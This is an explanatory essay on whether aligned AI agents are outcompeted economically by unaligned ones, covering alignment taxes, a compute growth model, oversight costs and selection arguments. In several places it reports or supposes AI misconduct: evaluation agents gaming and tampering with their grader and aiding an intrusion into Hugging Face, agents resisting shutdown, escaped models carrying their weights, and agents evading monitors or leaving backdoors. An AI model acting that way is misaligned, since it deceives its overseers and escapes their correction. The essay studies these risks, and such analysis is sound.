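# Do Aligned AI Agents Lose an Economic Competition Against Unaligned Ones?

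## What does it mean for aligned and unaligned AI agents to compete?

An AI agent is a program that carries out long tasks largely on its own, using tools such as a web browser, a code editor or a payment account. Today's agents run on large language models, and companies run many of them at a time. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) cite roughly 10,000 agents that OpenAI ran simultaneously on a single mathematical problem in September 2026. Agents need compute (chips, servers and electricity), which someone has to pay for. An agent that earns more than it costs can pay for more compute to run more copies of itself, whether its owner reinvests the profit or the agent controls the money. If this continues long enough, the agents that earn the most per unit of compute could end up using most of the compute available.

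AI alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend. Some economists and AI safety researchers worry that alignment is a handicap when agents compete economically. Someone has to review an aligned agent's work, the agent turns down some profitable jobs, and part of its earnings may go to people instead of into more compute. The dispute is about whether these burdens outweigh the ones an unaligned agent faces: people can shut it down, it has to spend money to stay in operation, and customers and suppliers have reason to avoid it.

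An aligned agent here means one that acts for the humans it serves, keeps to the limits they set and accepts correction, including shutdown. An unaligned agent pursues goals that its human principals (the people it is supposed to act for) do not share. Neither definition requires the goals to be good, so an agent that faithfully runs a fraud for a fraudster is aligned with the fraudster.

Published models define aligned and unaligned agents differently. In *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026), an aligned agent loses reward when it harms humans and yields to shutdown, while a misaligned one cares only about its task and resists shutdown. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, defines alignment as the weight, from 0 to 1, that an AI puts on human welfare relative to its own goal. At zero, the AI gives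 humans resources only in exchange for something it needs from them. In Lo and Zhao's model, aligned agents use some of their resources to provide a service to humans, while "self-directed" agents use all of theirs to replicate.

So some definitions are about obedience and others about generosity, and an agent can meet one kind without meeting the other. It might pay people a share of its income but evade every attempt to stop it, or follow every instruction but share nothing because its owner told it to reinvest.

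Behaviour that fits the unaligned definition has already occurred. Lo and Zhao recount that in a 2026 capability evaluation at OpenAI, roughly 1,200 agents devoted much of their activity to trying to understand, fool or tamper with the system that graded them. About 700 helped break into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This was not yet economic competition. Chassang (2026), in *Interactive Alignment*, points out that the official reports do not suggest the agents used resources to make full copies of themselves. Chassang thinks it more plausible that ideas spread as deviant agents persuaded others.

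### Three contests

Writers mean at least three kinds of competition when they ask whether aligned AI can compete, and they often use evidence about one kind to argue about another.

The most familiar competition is in the market for AI products, where firms and consumers choose between systems with more and fewer restrictions. The handicap here is usually called an "alignment tax". *Alignment Tax*, an entry on LessWrong, a forum that hosts much AI safety discussion, defines it as the extra cost of ensuring that a system is aligned, relative to building an unaligned alternative. This cost may be developer time, extra compute or lost performance. Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, argued in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, because customers can switch models so easily. Leike's example was OpenAI's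 image generator DALL·E 2, which launched with tighter safety measures than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney and saw less adoption. Leike acknowledged that the products also differed in other ways.

The tax can also be negative. OpenAI trained a version of GPT-3, called InstructGPT, to follow instructions, and most of the company's customers at the time preferred it to raw models of similar size. On average, human raters preferred even an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to the raw GPT-3 with 175 billion.

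Ely and Szentes (2024), in *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, model this market formally. Firms buy machines that they can monitor only through noisy signals of performance, and market prices reflect those signals. Prices can in principle reward alignment, but the machines' limited transparency restricts how well they do so. The agents own nothing in this contest, and a company can still withdraw whichever product wins. The danger is that competition pushes every supplier toward less restraint, which is a step in Dan Hendrycks's argument that natural selection favours selfish AI.

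Competition is different when an agent has to pay its own costs. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) analyses AI systems that keep themselves running without ongoing human participation. Such an agent breaks even when its expected revenue covers model use, outside tools, cloud servers, transaction fees and failed attempts. *What happens when AI agents become self-sustaining and begin to replicate?* describes an imaginary coding agent whose creator gives it $50 and leaves it to run on its own. The agent wins a $40 freelance job, builds the client a web page, and pays for its computing from its own wallet. One real attempt is Automaton, a project for AI that "earns its existence", which a developer who posts as Sigil announced in February 2026. Bankless' *Web 4 cost of autonomy* reproduces the announcement.

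A self-funding agent competes with an agent that has an owner, who pays for review, may take a profit and can switch the agent off. Clients may not know which kind they have hired. A self-funding agent is not necessarily unaligned. Qu and colleagues analyze only agents that keep pursuing an objective the developer chose, such as steady revenue. But once the developer has left, nobody reviews or corrects the agent, and its budget looks much like an unaligned agent's.

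In the long-run contest, agents compete over whose goals direct most of the world's resources once AI does most of the work. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Video and transcript of talk on "Can goodness compete?"* (2025), separates labour, the values that direct the labour, and the things those values are about. When a parent hires a security guard to protect their children, the guard supplies the labour, the parent supplies the values, and the children are what the parent values. Carlsmith thinks it nearly certain that human labour will eventually be uncompetitive. Human values could still do well if competitive machines act on them. One reason they might is Paul Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption, the idea that people with aligned AI can copy whatever an unaligned AI would do to gain influence. Chassang studies a bleaker version in which humans have no control and the agents themselves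 have to keep one another sharing with humans.

The result of one contest may be weak evidence about another. If a loosely filtered image generator outsells a strict one, we learn almost nothing about whether an agent with no owner could keep a server running for a year. And companies could gradually loosen the constraints on the products they sell even if all self-funding agents went bankrupt.

### Performance, cost and date

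"Competitive" is ambiguous too, and Kokotajlo (2020), in *Three kinds of competitiveness*, distinguishes three senses. A system is performance-competitive to the extent that it does the relevant tasks as well as its rivals. It is cost-competitive to the extent that it costs less to build or operate, and date-competitive to the extent that its makers can finish it sooner than rival systems, or not much later. Leike's taxes fall into nearly the same categories: lost performance, development expense and delay before deployment.

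Which kind of competitiveness matters depends on the situation. Kokotajlo sketches three scenarios as illustrations, not forecasts. In one, a single AI project passes a threshold after which its performance soars and its costs collapse, giving the faction behind it a decisive advantage. A rival project whose system is twice as capable at half the price loses if it takes 100 days longer to build. In another, the world economy speeds up over several decades and billions of AI agents come to dominate it, with no one holding most of the power. The designs that best combine performance and cost set the economy's values, and a few months' delay hardly matters. In the last, factions scheme against one another for almost a decade, and the cleverest AI advisers win, with their price mattering little.

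The gradual scenario is the closest to the question here. In it, Kokotajlo expects at least one unaligned AI to gain an advantage by cutting ethical corners that aligned AIs will not. But Kokotajlo adds that the gains may be small, in which case they matter only where competition on performance and cost is extremely intense. Small cost differences can accumulate in a slow contest, while a very fast one leaves no time to align any AI. Kokotajlo tentatively hopes for something in between.

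Performance and cost are partly interchangeable, since a developer can often get better results by spending more on computation. For this reason, a commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Three kinds of competitiveness* usually treats them as a single metric. The accounting below also does this, combining revenue and cost into one growth rate. It represents date as the amount of compute each side has at the start.

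### A simple growth accounting

Take a population of similar agents and let g be the monthly growth rate of the compute they run on. Then

g = (y − k − o − t − s)/q − λ

The term in brackets is the net yield, which is what a unit of compute earns in a month minus everything the agents spend or give away. Dividing the net yield by q, the price of one more unit, gives the rate at which the population can grow if it spends its whole net yield on compute. The last term, λ, is the removal hazard, the share of the population's compute lost each month to shutdown, seizure or withdrawal. All the numbers in this example are invented.

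| Symbol | Meaning | Aligned | Unaligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| y | monthly revenue per unit of compute | 100 | 100 |
| k | running cost | 60 | 60 |
| o | human oversight | 10 | 0 |
| t | amount handed to humans | 5 | 0 |
| s | survival cost (avoiding or recovering from shutdown) | 0 | 8 |
| y − k − o − t − s | net yield | 25 | 32 |
| q | price of one more unit of compute | 500 | 500 |
| λ | monthly removal hazard | 0.5% | unknown |
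| g | monthly growth | 4.5% | 6.4% − λ |

Before subtracting losses from removal, the unaligned population grows by 6.4% a month and the aligned population by 4.5%. The two grow at the same rate when removal takes 1.9% of the unaligned agents' compute each month. If each unit of compute faces the same risk every month, that corresponds to an average life of about 53 months. The unaligned share rises if unaligned agents last longer than this on average and falls if they last less.

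An unaligned population can therefore grow while its share shrinks. It grows when the removal hazard is below 6.4% a month, but its share rises only when the hazard is below 1.9%. Qu and colleagues propose that self-funding agents persist when new copies appear faster than people take old ones down. A population can meet this condition and still grow more slowly than the aligned one.

Losing revenue can hurt unaligned agents as much as being removed. If customer distrust or exclusion from platforms cuts their revenue from 100 to 85, their growth before removal drops to 3.4% a month, and they lose to the aligned population even if nobody ever shuts one down. Their advantage disappears once revenue falls to 90.5, a drop of 9.5%.

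The lead itself can be written out term by term. If both kinds of agent have the same running cost, the unaligned population's lead is

(difference in revenue + o + t − s)/q + aligned λ − unaligned λ

With the numbers above and no unaligned removals, this is (0 + 10 + 5 − 8)/500 + 0.5%, or 1.9 percentage points a month. If the price of compute, q, falls from 500 to 250, the break-even hazard rises from 1.9% to 3.3% a month, so people would have to remove unaligned agents much faster to keep them from outgrowing aligned ones. Cheaper compute helps both populations grow, but it also magnifies the effect of any difference in net yield.

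The figure of 10 for oversight may well be too low. *On Economics of ASI Agents* (Stakenborg, 2026) estimates what agents cost to run on long tasks. In one base case, an hour's worth of work costs $17.60 in compute and $30 in human review, and across plausible settings review makes up 45–70% of the total. At those proportions, o would be about as large as k or larger, and the aligned agents in the example would lose money. But much of that review is meant to catch ordinary mistakes, and clients of an unaligned agent would want it too, so only the extra review that alignment requires counts toward the cost difference between aligned and unaligned agents.

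A lead of 1.9 points a month makes little difference over a year or two, because the ratio between the two populations takes about three years to double. If the unaligned agents start with 1% of the compute, they need about 21 years to reach half, assuming that the lead lasts and nobody removes any of them. If the aligned population instead starts a year earlier, from the same size, it has about 70% more compute when its rival appears, and the rival needs about two and a half years to catch up.

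Xu and Shulman (2021), in *Rogue AGI Embodies Valuable Intellectual Property*, use an AI that escapes from the company that trained it to show why starting size matters. The company begins with between 100 and 1,000,000 times the AI's resources, so the alignment tax would have to be very large for the AI to end up with much of the world's wealth. They compare the AI to a rogue employee who leaves a trillion-dollar hedge fund with $100 million, a ten-thousandth as much. Even if dishonest methods let the employee double his capital relative to the fund's every year, he would need 13 years to catch up. With the growth-rate lead in the worked example, he would need more than 40 years.

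Xu and Shulman then weaken their own comparison by noting that the employee also knows the fund's trading strategies, and that the escaped AI carries its own weights, the numbers produced by training that define the model. In an example where the model cost a trillion dollars to train, they estimate that its weights would be worth between $50 billion and $1.5 trillion to a competitor. An escaped AI that can find such a buyer is far less than a million times poorer than its former owner.

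Commenters on Xu and Shulman's post objected to measuring the contest in resources at all. Donald Hobson replied that a small agent can sabotage a large company, steal from it or subvert assets the company nominally controls. Kokotajlo made a similar objection and pointed to the conquistadors, who defeated far larger forces. These objections apply fully to the growth accounting, which describes agents that earn money and buy compute but has no term for theft or conquest.

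The model is a simplification even as economics. It holds revenue per unit constant however many agents there are, whereas in a real market prices fall as supply grows. An agent that rents servers pays almost nothing up front, so its expansion may depend on finding customers and hardly at all on q. A company can grow on investors' money long before it has profits to reinvest, which a self-funding agent would find harder. Removal may not be steady either. Lo and Zhao stress that agents of one lineage (a family of copies and close variants) share weights and infrastructure, so a single failure can hit them all together. An average of 1.9% a month could mean small regular losses or one near-total loss every few years, and a lineage might not recover from the latter.

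### How much to hand over is a choice

The term t is the most closely tied to the purpose of alignment and the easiest to change, but several formal models treat it as fixed. In Chassang's model, farming agents produce beer, send part of it to humans and use the rest to expand. An agent that weights sharing and keeping equally sends half, and its chance of acquiring a new farm is half that of an agent with the same output that keeps everything. Mohseni's AI variants also grow in proportion to the resources they keep. Aligned variants leave humans a share, while misaligned ones leave nothing. Slower growth is therefore part of how these models define alignment.

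The owner of an aligned agent has more freedom than that. A company can pay no dividends for years and still belong to its shareholders. Similarly, a person who owns a population of agents can tell them to put every dollar into compute, and they are no less aligned for doing so. With t at zero in the worked example, aligned growth rises from 4.5% to 5.5% a month and the unaligned lead shrinks to 0.9 percentage points. The ratio between the populations then takes nearly seven years to double. Unaligned agents would need an average life of about 111 months to keep up, roughly twice as long as before.

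Not every benefit to humans is part of t, either. When an agent repairs someone's software for a fee, the client is better off and the fee counts as revenue. Only what the agents give away, or pay out to an owner who spends it, slows their growth. Unaligned agents may also have to give up some of their income. Qu and colleagues describe an arrangement in which each self-funding agent has a private wallet and a second one that it shares with its developer. Once the private balance passes a threshold, the agent transfers part of the surplus to the shared wallet, so the developer in effect taxes agents that no longer take instructions.

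Carlsmith applies the same idea on a cosmic scale in a talk. A utilitarian and a paperclip-maximizing machine can behave identically while they gather resources, and differ only in what they then do with them. The exception is what Carlsmith calls "locusts", which pursue growth for its own sake. Agents that want the resources for something else must eventually slow or stop their growth to use them, but locusts never have to.

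Postponement also has more ordinary limits. Owners have living costs, governments collect taxes, and people who own no agents gain nothing from someone else's reinvestment. A deferred payment is worth something only if the agents still accept instructions when it falls due, and by then they may control far more compute than they did at the start. An owner can put off t for years, but putting off o that long would be reckless, because review is how the owner finds out whether the agents would still pay.

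## How much does human oversight cost an agent?

Human oversight can cost an aligned agent money in four ways. People spend time reviewing its output, and software that monitors it for dangerous behaviour uses compute. Safety training may make the underlying model worse or better at its work. The agent also loses income when it refuses a job or waits for someone to approve a step. In the growth accounting, review and monitoring add to o, the cost of oversight, while weaker performance and lost income reduce y, the revenue per unit of compute.

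### What it costs to review a long task

The earlier figures of $17.60 in compute and $30 in review assume that an agent takes 80 steps, at 22 cents each, to do what a person does in an hour. They also assume that a reviewer paid $150 an hour spends a fifth as long on each attempt as a person would need to do the task. Under these assumptions, review is 63% of the total cost.

The bill depends mostly on how often the agent fails, because someone has to review the failed attempts too. The model gives the chance of success as

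P = 2^(−(L/H)^κ)

where L is the length of the task, in hours of skilled human work, and H is the agent's 50% time horizon, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. This is a Weibull curve, which engineers use to describe how long machines last before they break. The exponent κ sets how the risk of failure changes as the work goes on. At κ = 1 the agent is as likely to fail in the last hour as in the first, which is what the philosopher Toby Ord originally proposed. Below 1, an agent that survives the early hours becomes less likely to fail in the later ones. Gus Hamilton, reanalysing the same data, estimated κ at 0.6 to 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for humans. The cost model uses 0.7.

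On average the agent needs 1/P attempts to succeed once, so a successful result costs

L × ($17.60 + $30) × 2^((L/H)^κ)

For example, a person would do a 40-hour task for $6,000. Each attempt by an agent costs $704 in compute and $1,200 in review. An agent with a five-hour horizon succeeds 5.1% of the time, so it needs 19.5 attempts on average and costs $37,172. An agent with a 40-hour horizon needs two attempts on average and costs $3,808.

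| 50% time horizon | Expected attempts | Compute | Review | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 19.5 | $13,744 | $23,427 | $37,172 |
| 12 hours | 5.0 | $3,500 | $6,000 | $9,500 |
| 16 hours | 3.7 | $2,600 | $4,500 | $7,100 |
| 40 hours | 2.0 | $1,408 | $2,400 | $3,808 |

Even if compute were free, work by the weakest agent in the table would cost $23,427, almost four times what the person charges. Cheaper compute also raises review's share of the total cost, to 79% if a step costs 10 cents instead of 22. Halving review time while a step still costs 22 cents lowers the share to 46%.

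The five-hour horizon was out of date almost as soon as the model appeared. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures horizons on tasks that human experts have also attempted. In March, Cotra (2026) reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66. By the formula, the 40-hour task costs about $9,500 at a 12-hour horizon, $33,000 at 5.3 hours and $3,100 at 66 hours. The agent becomes cheaper than the person at a horizon of about 19.5 hours, well inside the confidence interval.

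The current horizon is hard to determine. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has carried a warning since May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, because the test suite has too few tasks that long. METR has since added much longer tasks, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives the doubling time in the original plot as four months. At that rate, the 12-hour horizon in March would reach about 57 hours in December, and the 40-hour task would cost about $3,300.

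The growth rate of time horizons is more certain than their length. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation of the analysis, while a systematic error in the human completion times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. If the projected 57 hours is too high by that much, the task costs about $5,000, which is still less than the person charges. These calculations keep the price at 22 cents per step, but the model's author expects better models to cost more.

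### Benchmark tasks and real work

METR's tasks are self-contained, and a computer can score them. On real assignments, the horizons are far shorter. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares projections based on METR's data with internal figures from OpenAI and Google. In the projections, the best model of September 2026 succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of 26.7 hours. Naam puts this at 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, so the real horizons at 80% success are about 12 and 9 minutes.

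The results look better when half the attempts are allowed to fail. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents, working without human help, complete 46% of research tasks that would take two to four hours. If 46% is the success rate at three hours, the formula gives about 117 attempts for the 40-hour task, at a cost of more than $220,000.

Nobody would pay that, and retrying often doesn't help. The formula treats attempts as independent, so a failure doesn't lower the chance that the next attempt succeeds. But when METR tested a GPT-5 agent on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, the agent always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A sensible company would give up after a few failures and hand the job to a person, so its cost would be a few wasted attempts plus the person's fee.

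The company could also split the work. If a 40-hour task divides cleanly into eight five-hour pieces, an agent with a five-hour horizon needs two attempts at each on average, and the total cost is $3,808, the same as for an agent with a 40-hour horizon. But this works only if someone checks each piece before the next one starts. If nobody checks until the end, all eight pieces have to succeed in the same run, which happens once in 256 runs. One agent working straight through would succeed about once in 20. Review in the middle of a job therefore makes the work cheaper, because skipping it leads to more failed runs.

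Not every task can be split like this. METR chooses tasks that people can't trivially split, such as debugging a complex system where each fix reveals a new problem. Splitting a task also takes someone's time, which the $3,808 doesn't include.

Heavy users also appear to review much less than a fifth of what their agents do. Udinmwen reports that AI researchers spend up to $23,000 a day on coding agents. At $17.60 an hour, that would buy about 1,300 hours of work, and reviewing a fifth of it would take 260 hours. Ten hours of review a day by one researcher would add $1,500, or 6% of the combined total. Either this work needs far less checking than assumed in the model, or most of it goes unread.

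### Monitors and classifiers

Automated monitoring costs much less, and the compute it needs has fallen quickly. Anthropic's classifiers are models that read a conversation and block exchanges about dangerous subjects such as chemical weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong, Mu and colleagues, 2025) reported that these classifiers added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) described a version that uses about a fortieth of the compute of a simple classifier that reads every exchange in full. Anthropic put the new version's overhead at roughly 1%.

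Much of the saving came from running a cheap check on all traffic and an expensive one only on what looked suspicious. The cheap check partly reuses calculations the main model has already made. For the agent in the cost model, monitoring would add $4.17 to an hour's worth of work at the 2025 rate and 18 cents at the 2026 rate, compared with $30 for human review.

These classifiers are designed to detect users who want help with something dangerous. Detecting an agent that is working against its own principals is harder, because the agent may be trying to hide what it does and the evidence may be spread over thousands of steps. The 1% is therefore a fair estimate of the cost of having software read everything an agent writes, but a poor estimate of what a company would have to spend to replace the human reviewer.

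### Does safety training make models worse?

In 2022, alignment training did not seem to make large models less capable. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic found that it improved their larger models on almost all the language tests they tried, though it made their smaller models worse. Those models answered immediately, whereas today's reasoning models first work through a problem at length, and safety training can interfere with that reasoning.

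*Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu, Ilhan and colleagues, 2025) found that training reasoning models further on examples of safe behaviour made their reasoning less accurate. Accuracy fell by about 7% when the examples included some reasoning, and by about 31% when they were curt refusals. The curt refusals also reduced harmful answers much more.

Other researchers soon found ways to make models safer with less loss of reasoning. In *STAR-1* (2025), Wang, Tu, Wang and colleagues trained models on 1,000 carefully selected examples, and safety scores rose by 40% on average while reasoning fell by 1.1%. In *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025), Xue and Mirzasoleiman trained only a small set of added weights and left the original ones unchanged. This made the models about as safe as full retraining did, with little or no loss of reasoning. The 31% loss therefore reflects one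 crude method. All of these experiments used open models much smaller than the leading ones and added safety training at the end, whereas a large developer can include it throughout training.

The cost of a given performance loss depends on the job. If safety training shortens an agent's time horizon by 10%, a 40-hour task becomes about 5% more expensive for an agent whose horizon was 40 hours, and about 26% more expensive for one whose horizon was five hours. The increase is larger for the second agent because the loss compounds over a job that was already too long for it. A small performance loss has little effect on agents that stay within their horizon, so it matters most to whoever is pushing agents to the limit of what they can do.

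### Refusals, delays and approvals

Sharma and colleagues found in 2025 that the first classifiers increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points on Anthropic's ordinary traffic. The newer system's refusal rate was 0.05%, so someone asking a chatbot a single question had a one in 2,000 chance of being refused. An agent on a 40-hour task makes about 3,200 calls to its model, so at the same rate it would get between one and two refusals per task, compared with about 12 added by the first classifiers.

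Those averages are too high for some trades and too low for others, because refusals cluster around particular subjects. A bookkeeping agent may never encounter one, while an agent in a virology laboratory encounters them constantly. A refused call also need not end the job, since the agent can often try another approach. The lost revenue is probably close to nothing in most trades and large in a few, where an unrestricted seller would have the customers to itself.

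Waiting for people matters more in some businesses than in others. In the cost model, an agent running continuously takes two to four days to do a task that takes a person two weeks. Reviewing the work takes another 16 hours, or two working days. If it passes the first time, the client gets it in four to six days, much sooner than from a person but later than from an unreviewed agent. Few people who order a website will care about the delay, but a trading firm or a company in the middle of a cyberattack would.

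Developers can remove some of the time agents spend waiting for approval without giving up control. Coding agents used to stop and ask permission before many of their actions. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes running the company's coding agent inside a sandbox, a closed-off environment where it can reach only files and websites that people have approved in advance. In the company's own use, this cut permission requests by 84%.

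### Which costs stay tied to human time

Monitoring is getting cheaper along with the rest of computing. The safety tax in the published experiments fell from 31% to about 1% within months, and sandboxes have replaced many human approvals. The remaining burden is the time people spend judging whether the work is good and whether the agent did what they wanted.

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, build a theory of the whole economy around the cost of checking agents' work. In their model, the cost of automating a task falls exponentially as compute and knowledge accumulate, while the cost of verifying the result depends on human time and experience. The gap between what agents can do and what people can afford to check therefore widens. They think this explains why chatbots, image generators and short pieces of code caught on first, since a person can check their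 output in seconds. The danger is work that is cheap to automate but too expensive to verify, which they call the "Runaway Risk Zone".

Catalini and colleagues also expect a shortage of people able to check agents' work. Experts learn their trade by doing routine work when they are young, and agents are taking over that work. Meanwhile, senior staff turn what they know into training data for their replacements. Catalini and colleagues treat alignment as needing maintenance, because agents drift from what people intend if oversight stays fixed while the gap grows. On this view, o is a permanent cost that rises with the agents' abilities. In the growth accounting, that would widen the unaligned agents' lead even as everything else got cheaper.

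The argument is weakest where it infers that verification will be expensive because human hours are. An hour of an expert's time won't get cheaper, but a piece of work may need fewer of those hours. Once a programmer has written a good set of tests, an agent can run them on every attempt for almost nothing. Agents can also do some of the checking well. Udinmwen reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks checking training runs, but failed on 75% of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs a finished model.

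Judgment is harder to hand over to AI. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's latest evaluations, and Newsroom America describes two of the tests that required judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The newest models have moved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" on designing evaluations within a year, so this limit may not last long either. Few companies have more reason than OpenAI to automate choosing research priorities and judging results, but people there still do both, according to its *Research acceleration* (2026).

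Catalini and colleagues warn against letting AI check AI, because the checker may share the worker's blind spots. In the cost model, an AI checker is assumed to catch 90% of an agent's bad results if its mistakes are independent of the agent's, but only 45% if their mistakes are strongly correlated. If half of the agent's results are bad, about a third of what reaches the client in the correlated case is still bad. For ordinary mistakes, a company can reduce the overlap by using a checker from another developer. But a checker from the same lineage as the agent is close to useless against the risk that the whole lineage has acquired goals of its own.

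### Does an agent gain by skipping review?

Skipping human review of an agent's work saves $30 on every hour's worth of work, but the buyer must check its quality if the seller doesn't.

A seller that skips human review shifts the cost of review to the client, who then pays less for the work. Suppose an agent succeeds half the time on the 40-hour task, and a good result is worth $6,000 to the client. A seller that reviews every attempt spends $3,808 per good result and earns $2,192. A rival delivers every attempt without review. The client has to spend $1,200 checking each delivery and rejects half of them, so each good result takes two deliveries and $2,400 of checking. The client will therefore pay at most $1,800 per delivery. After spending $704 on compute, the rival earns $1,096 per delivery, or $2,192 per good result, the same as the seller that reviews.

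The rival does have the advantage if the client can check the work more cheaply than the seller can, perhaps because the client knows the project better, or if the client doesn't realise that half the work is bad. That kind of deception is more profitable at first. In the cost model, the estimated profit on each delivered job is $8,492 without review and $3,259 with it. But agents work fast, and a client who orders ten jobs a month will almost certainly find a bad one in the first month. In a simulation where 10% of such clients leave each month, the company that reviews has the higher monthly profit by about month seven and the higher total profit by about month 15. When half of them leave each month, it reaches those points in months three and five. These figures are illustrative, since the departure rates are guesses.

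Unreviewed work from today's best models would probably have to sell at a discount. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its staff's work, and none met its standard for employees. METR also found that agents perform substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole than when a computer scores it. A seller that relied on automatic tests alone would therefore deliver some work that passes the tests but that a human reviewer would find inadequate.

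Reputation works poorly when clients buy rarely or can't recognise a failure. Someone who commissions an annual audit or a piece of infrastructure may not discover for years that the work was bad. A company that uses agents internally has no outside client to complain. Clients may also be satisfied with an AI checker that catches obvious mistakes but would miss an agent pursuing its own ends.

Some oversight benefits people other than the buyer. A client will pay to know that the software works, but may pay nothing to know that the agent didn't copy itself to another server or leave a backdoor it could use against someone else. Catalini and colleagues call this hidden harm a "Trojan Horse" externality. A company that deploys unverified agents keeps the savings while everyone else bears the risk, so skipping the checks is rational for the company even when it is bad for society.

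Nobody seems to have measured how much of a reviewer's time goes to checks that no client will pay for. If it were a tenth, the aligned agent's cost disadvantage would be $3 on every $47.60, or about 6%.

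## Does market competition select for unaligned agents?

A 6% cost difference hardly matters in a single sale, but it could matter a lot after many rounds of copying, because companies run more copies of the agents that earn more and build the next versions from them. Biologists call this process selection, and Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that it will shape AI agents as it shaped animals.

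In 1970, the biologist Richard Lewontin listed three conditions for natural selection: individuals differ, the differences affect how many descendants they leave, and descendants resemble their parents. None of these requires DNA, and Hendrycks thinks AI agents meet all three, since developers offer many different agents, customers prefer some to others, and successful agents pass on features to their successors. He imagines that AI agents could go through millions or billions of generations in one human lifetime.

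The claim that selection favours selfish agents rests partly on the argument that constraints reduce an agent's profits. If one company tells its agent never to break the law and a rival tells its agent not to get caught, the rival's agent can do everything the first one can, plus a few profitable illegal things. It therefore earns more on average, and companies copy it more. Hendrycks expects oversight to erode in a similar way. People check an agent's work carefully at first, but after months without a correction, the company drops the checks to save money. One careful developer can't prevent this, because less careful ones will outcompete it.

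An unaligned agent's extra options help it only if nobody treats it differently for having them. A client who knows that an agent will break the law whenever it can get away with it may wonder whether it will also cheat them. The argument that unaligned agents have an advantage is strongest where clients can't tell them from aligned ones, or where the harm falls on someone other than the client.

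### Domesticated or feral?

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich reply in *The Selfish Machine* by comparing AI development to the breeding of domestic animals. Dogs also meet Lewontin's conditions, but people decided which dogs bred and often chose docile ones. A dog can be friendly even though its genes are "selfish" in the technical sense of spreading at the expense of other genes. Strong competition to be copied therefore favors whatever traits the people in charge of the copying want, which need not include aggression.

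Boudry and Friederich also think AI development is a poor example of natural selection. They use philosopher of biology Peter Godfrey-Smith's idea that a process can be more or less Darwinian. In the clearest cases, small random changes pass from parent to offspring. AI engineers make large changes on purpose, can foresee some of the effects, and copy ideas from their competitors. Copying weakens selection because a good idea can outlive the lineage it came from. It can help alignment, since a company can adopt a rival's cheap monitoring method, but it can also hurt if Chassang is right that deviant agents in OpenAI's evaluation spread their ideas by persuading others.

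The comparison with breeding is less reassuring when the buyer doesn't bear the harm. Breeders have produced bulldogs that struggle to breathe because buyers liked flat faces. Boudry and Friederich discuss nuclear energy and aviation as other risky technologies that developed under competition. But a plane crash is public and extremely expensive for the airline, so airlines have a strong reason to want safe planes. A company has much less reason to want safe agents if its agents harm strangers and nobody notices.

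Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that superintelligent AIs would pose a grave danger if they were to "go feral", reproducing without human supervision and competing with one another. The two sides therefore disagree largely about who controls how AIs are copied.

In an April 2026 paper in the journal PNAS, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels named the two situations. The abstract, reproduced in the Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, describes a "breeder" scenario, in which humans set the criteria for success and control reproduction, and an "ecosystem" scenario, in which selection arises from an open environment. Self-funding agents that pay for their own copies would belong to the ecosystem scenario.

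They consider even the breeder scenario dangerous. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* summarises their reasons. Animal breeders selected for traits, such as higher milk yield, that had no effect on their control over reproduction. But AI developers select for cognitive ability, which also makes a system better at deceiving people and evading control. Imperfect control also selects most strongly for systems that escape it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria.

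Monitoring can raise the share of misbehaving agents that evade detection, much as antibiotics raise the share of resistant bacteria, even as it reduces the total number. In a hypothetical population of 1,000 misbehaving agents, 10 can evade a monitor that catches 90% of the others in each round. After two rounds, about 10 of the others remain alongside the 10 evaders. The evaders' share has risen from 1% to half, while the number of misbehaving agents has fallen from 1,000 to about 20. How much danger remains depends on whether those 20 can multiply. A company that decides how many copies run can replace the whole population with an earlier version, which nobody could do with bacteria or with agents that rent their own servers.

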